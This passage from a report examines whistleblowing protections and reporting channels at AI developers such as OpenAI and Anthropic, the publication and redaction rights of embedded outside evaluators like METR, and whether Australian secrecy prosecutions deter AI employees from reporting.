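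The useful records of the Medicare breach would be the date an employee first saw the evidence, any report that employee made, and the date a manager decided to tell Australia. American law, which is mainly designed for reports to American authorities, would have given doubtful protection to an employee in San Francisco who called the Australian government directly, and the PID Act would probably have given none.

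### Developers' own reporting policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI also gives April 2024 as the publication date in one place, probably because the anonymous hotline started that month. The policy forbids retaliation and expressly allows staff to report to government agencies, including the SEC.

AIWI's preliminary review found three weaknesses. The promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. The company could use lawyer-client confidentiality to keep the results of an investigation out of a later lawsuit. It is also unclear how independent the people who handle reports are of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. Transformer similarly wrote in December 2025 that the channels ran through the same legal team that would defend the company.

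In January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish the rest. That month's edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-criticism agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. OpenAI and Google scored seven. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores, reported by AIWI, measure what companies have put in writing, so they are a poor guide to how managers behave.

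Koch has asked companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to doing so. These figures would show whether staff use the reporting channels and whether reports lead to anything, but they would not count people who never reported.

On classified work, a company hotline is of little use unless the person who takes the call is cleared for the project.

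### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

Outside evaluators can uncover a failure that no employee dares to report. In September 2026, the evaluators' position at OpenAI looked weak. Senator Blumenthal told Altman in a letter that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' behaviour (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The three dismissed employees then feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to stop working with METR.

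In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a month earlier. It gave six METR staff access like its own employees have, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

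The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a government that can compel the bank to cooperate, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The power to redact is reasonable where a report would reveal trade secrets or show criminals how to misuse a model. It becomes a problem if the company alone decides what counts as confidential, because it can usually describe an embarrassing test result that way. Readers can seldom tell whether a redacted passage was dangerous or only embarrassing.

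These arrangements also give employees a knowledgeable outsider to talk to. But if Korbak's account is correct, an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can be dismissed for how he does it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule that employees may answer an evaluator's questions, and that nobody may punish them for an honest answer, would deal with much of the problem.

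Evaluators without security clearances probably have no access to classified work, and even those with clearances could publish classified results only if the government agreed.

### No known case involves classified information

None of these AI employees is known to have disclosed classified information or been charged with a crime. They described being punished or threatened with dismissal, loss of equity, damage to their reputations and enforcement of contracts. Ian Brinksman had a similar technical job but worked for a CIA contractor.

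No one involved is known to have cited the prosecutions of McBride, Witness K or Collaery. The Korbak, Wang and Balesni letter discusses at length the fear of sudden dismissal under unclear rules, but does not mention prosecution. Kokotajlo worried about his equity, his confidentiality obligations and media attention. No OpenAI employee is known to have mentioned the Australian cases even in response to the Medicare breach, which directly involved the Australian government.

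This is some evidence that AI employees on commercial work seldom think about those prosecutions. It is very weak evidence about cleared engineers on defence projects, who would have the most reason to know about the prosecutions. An engineer who had read about McBride and decided to keep quiet would not have explained that decision in an open letter.
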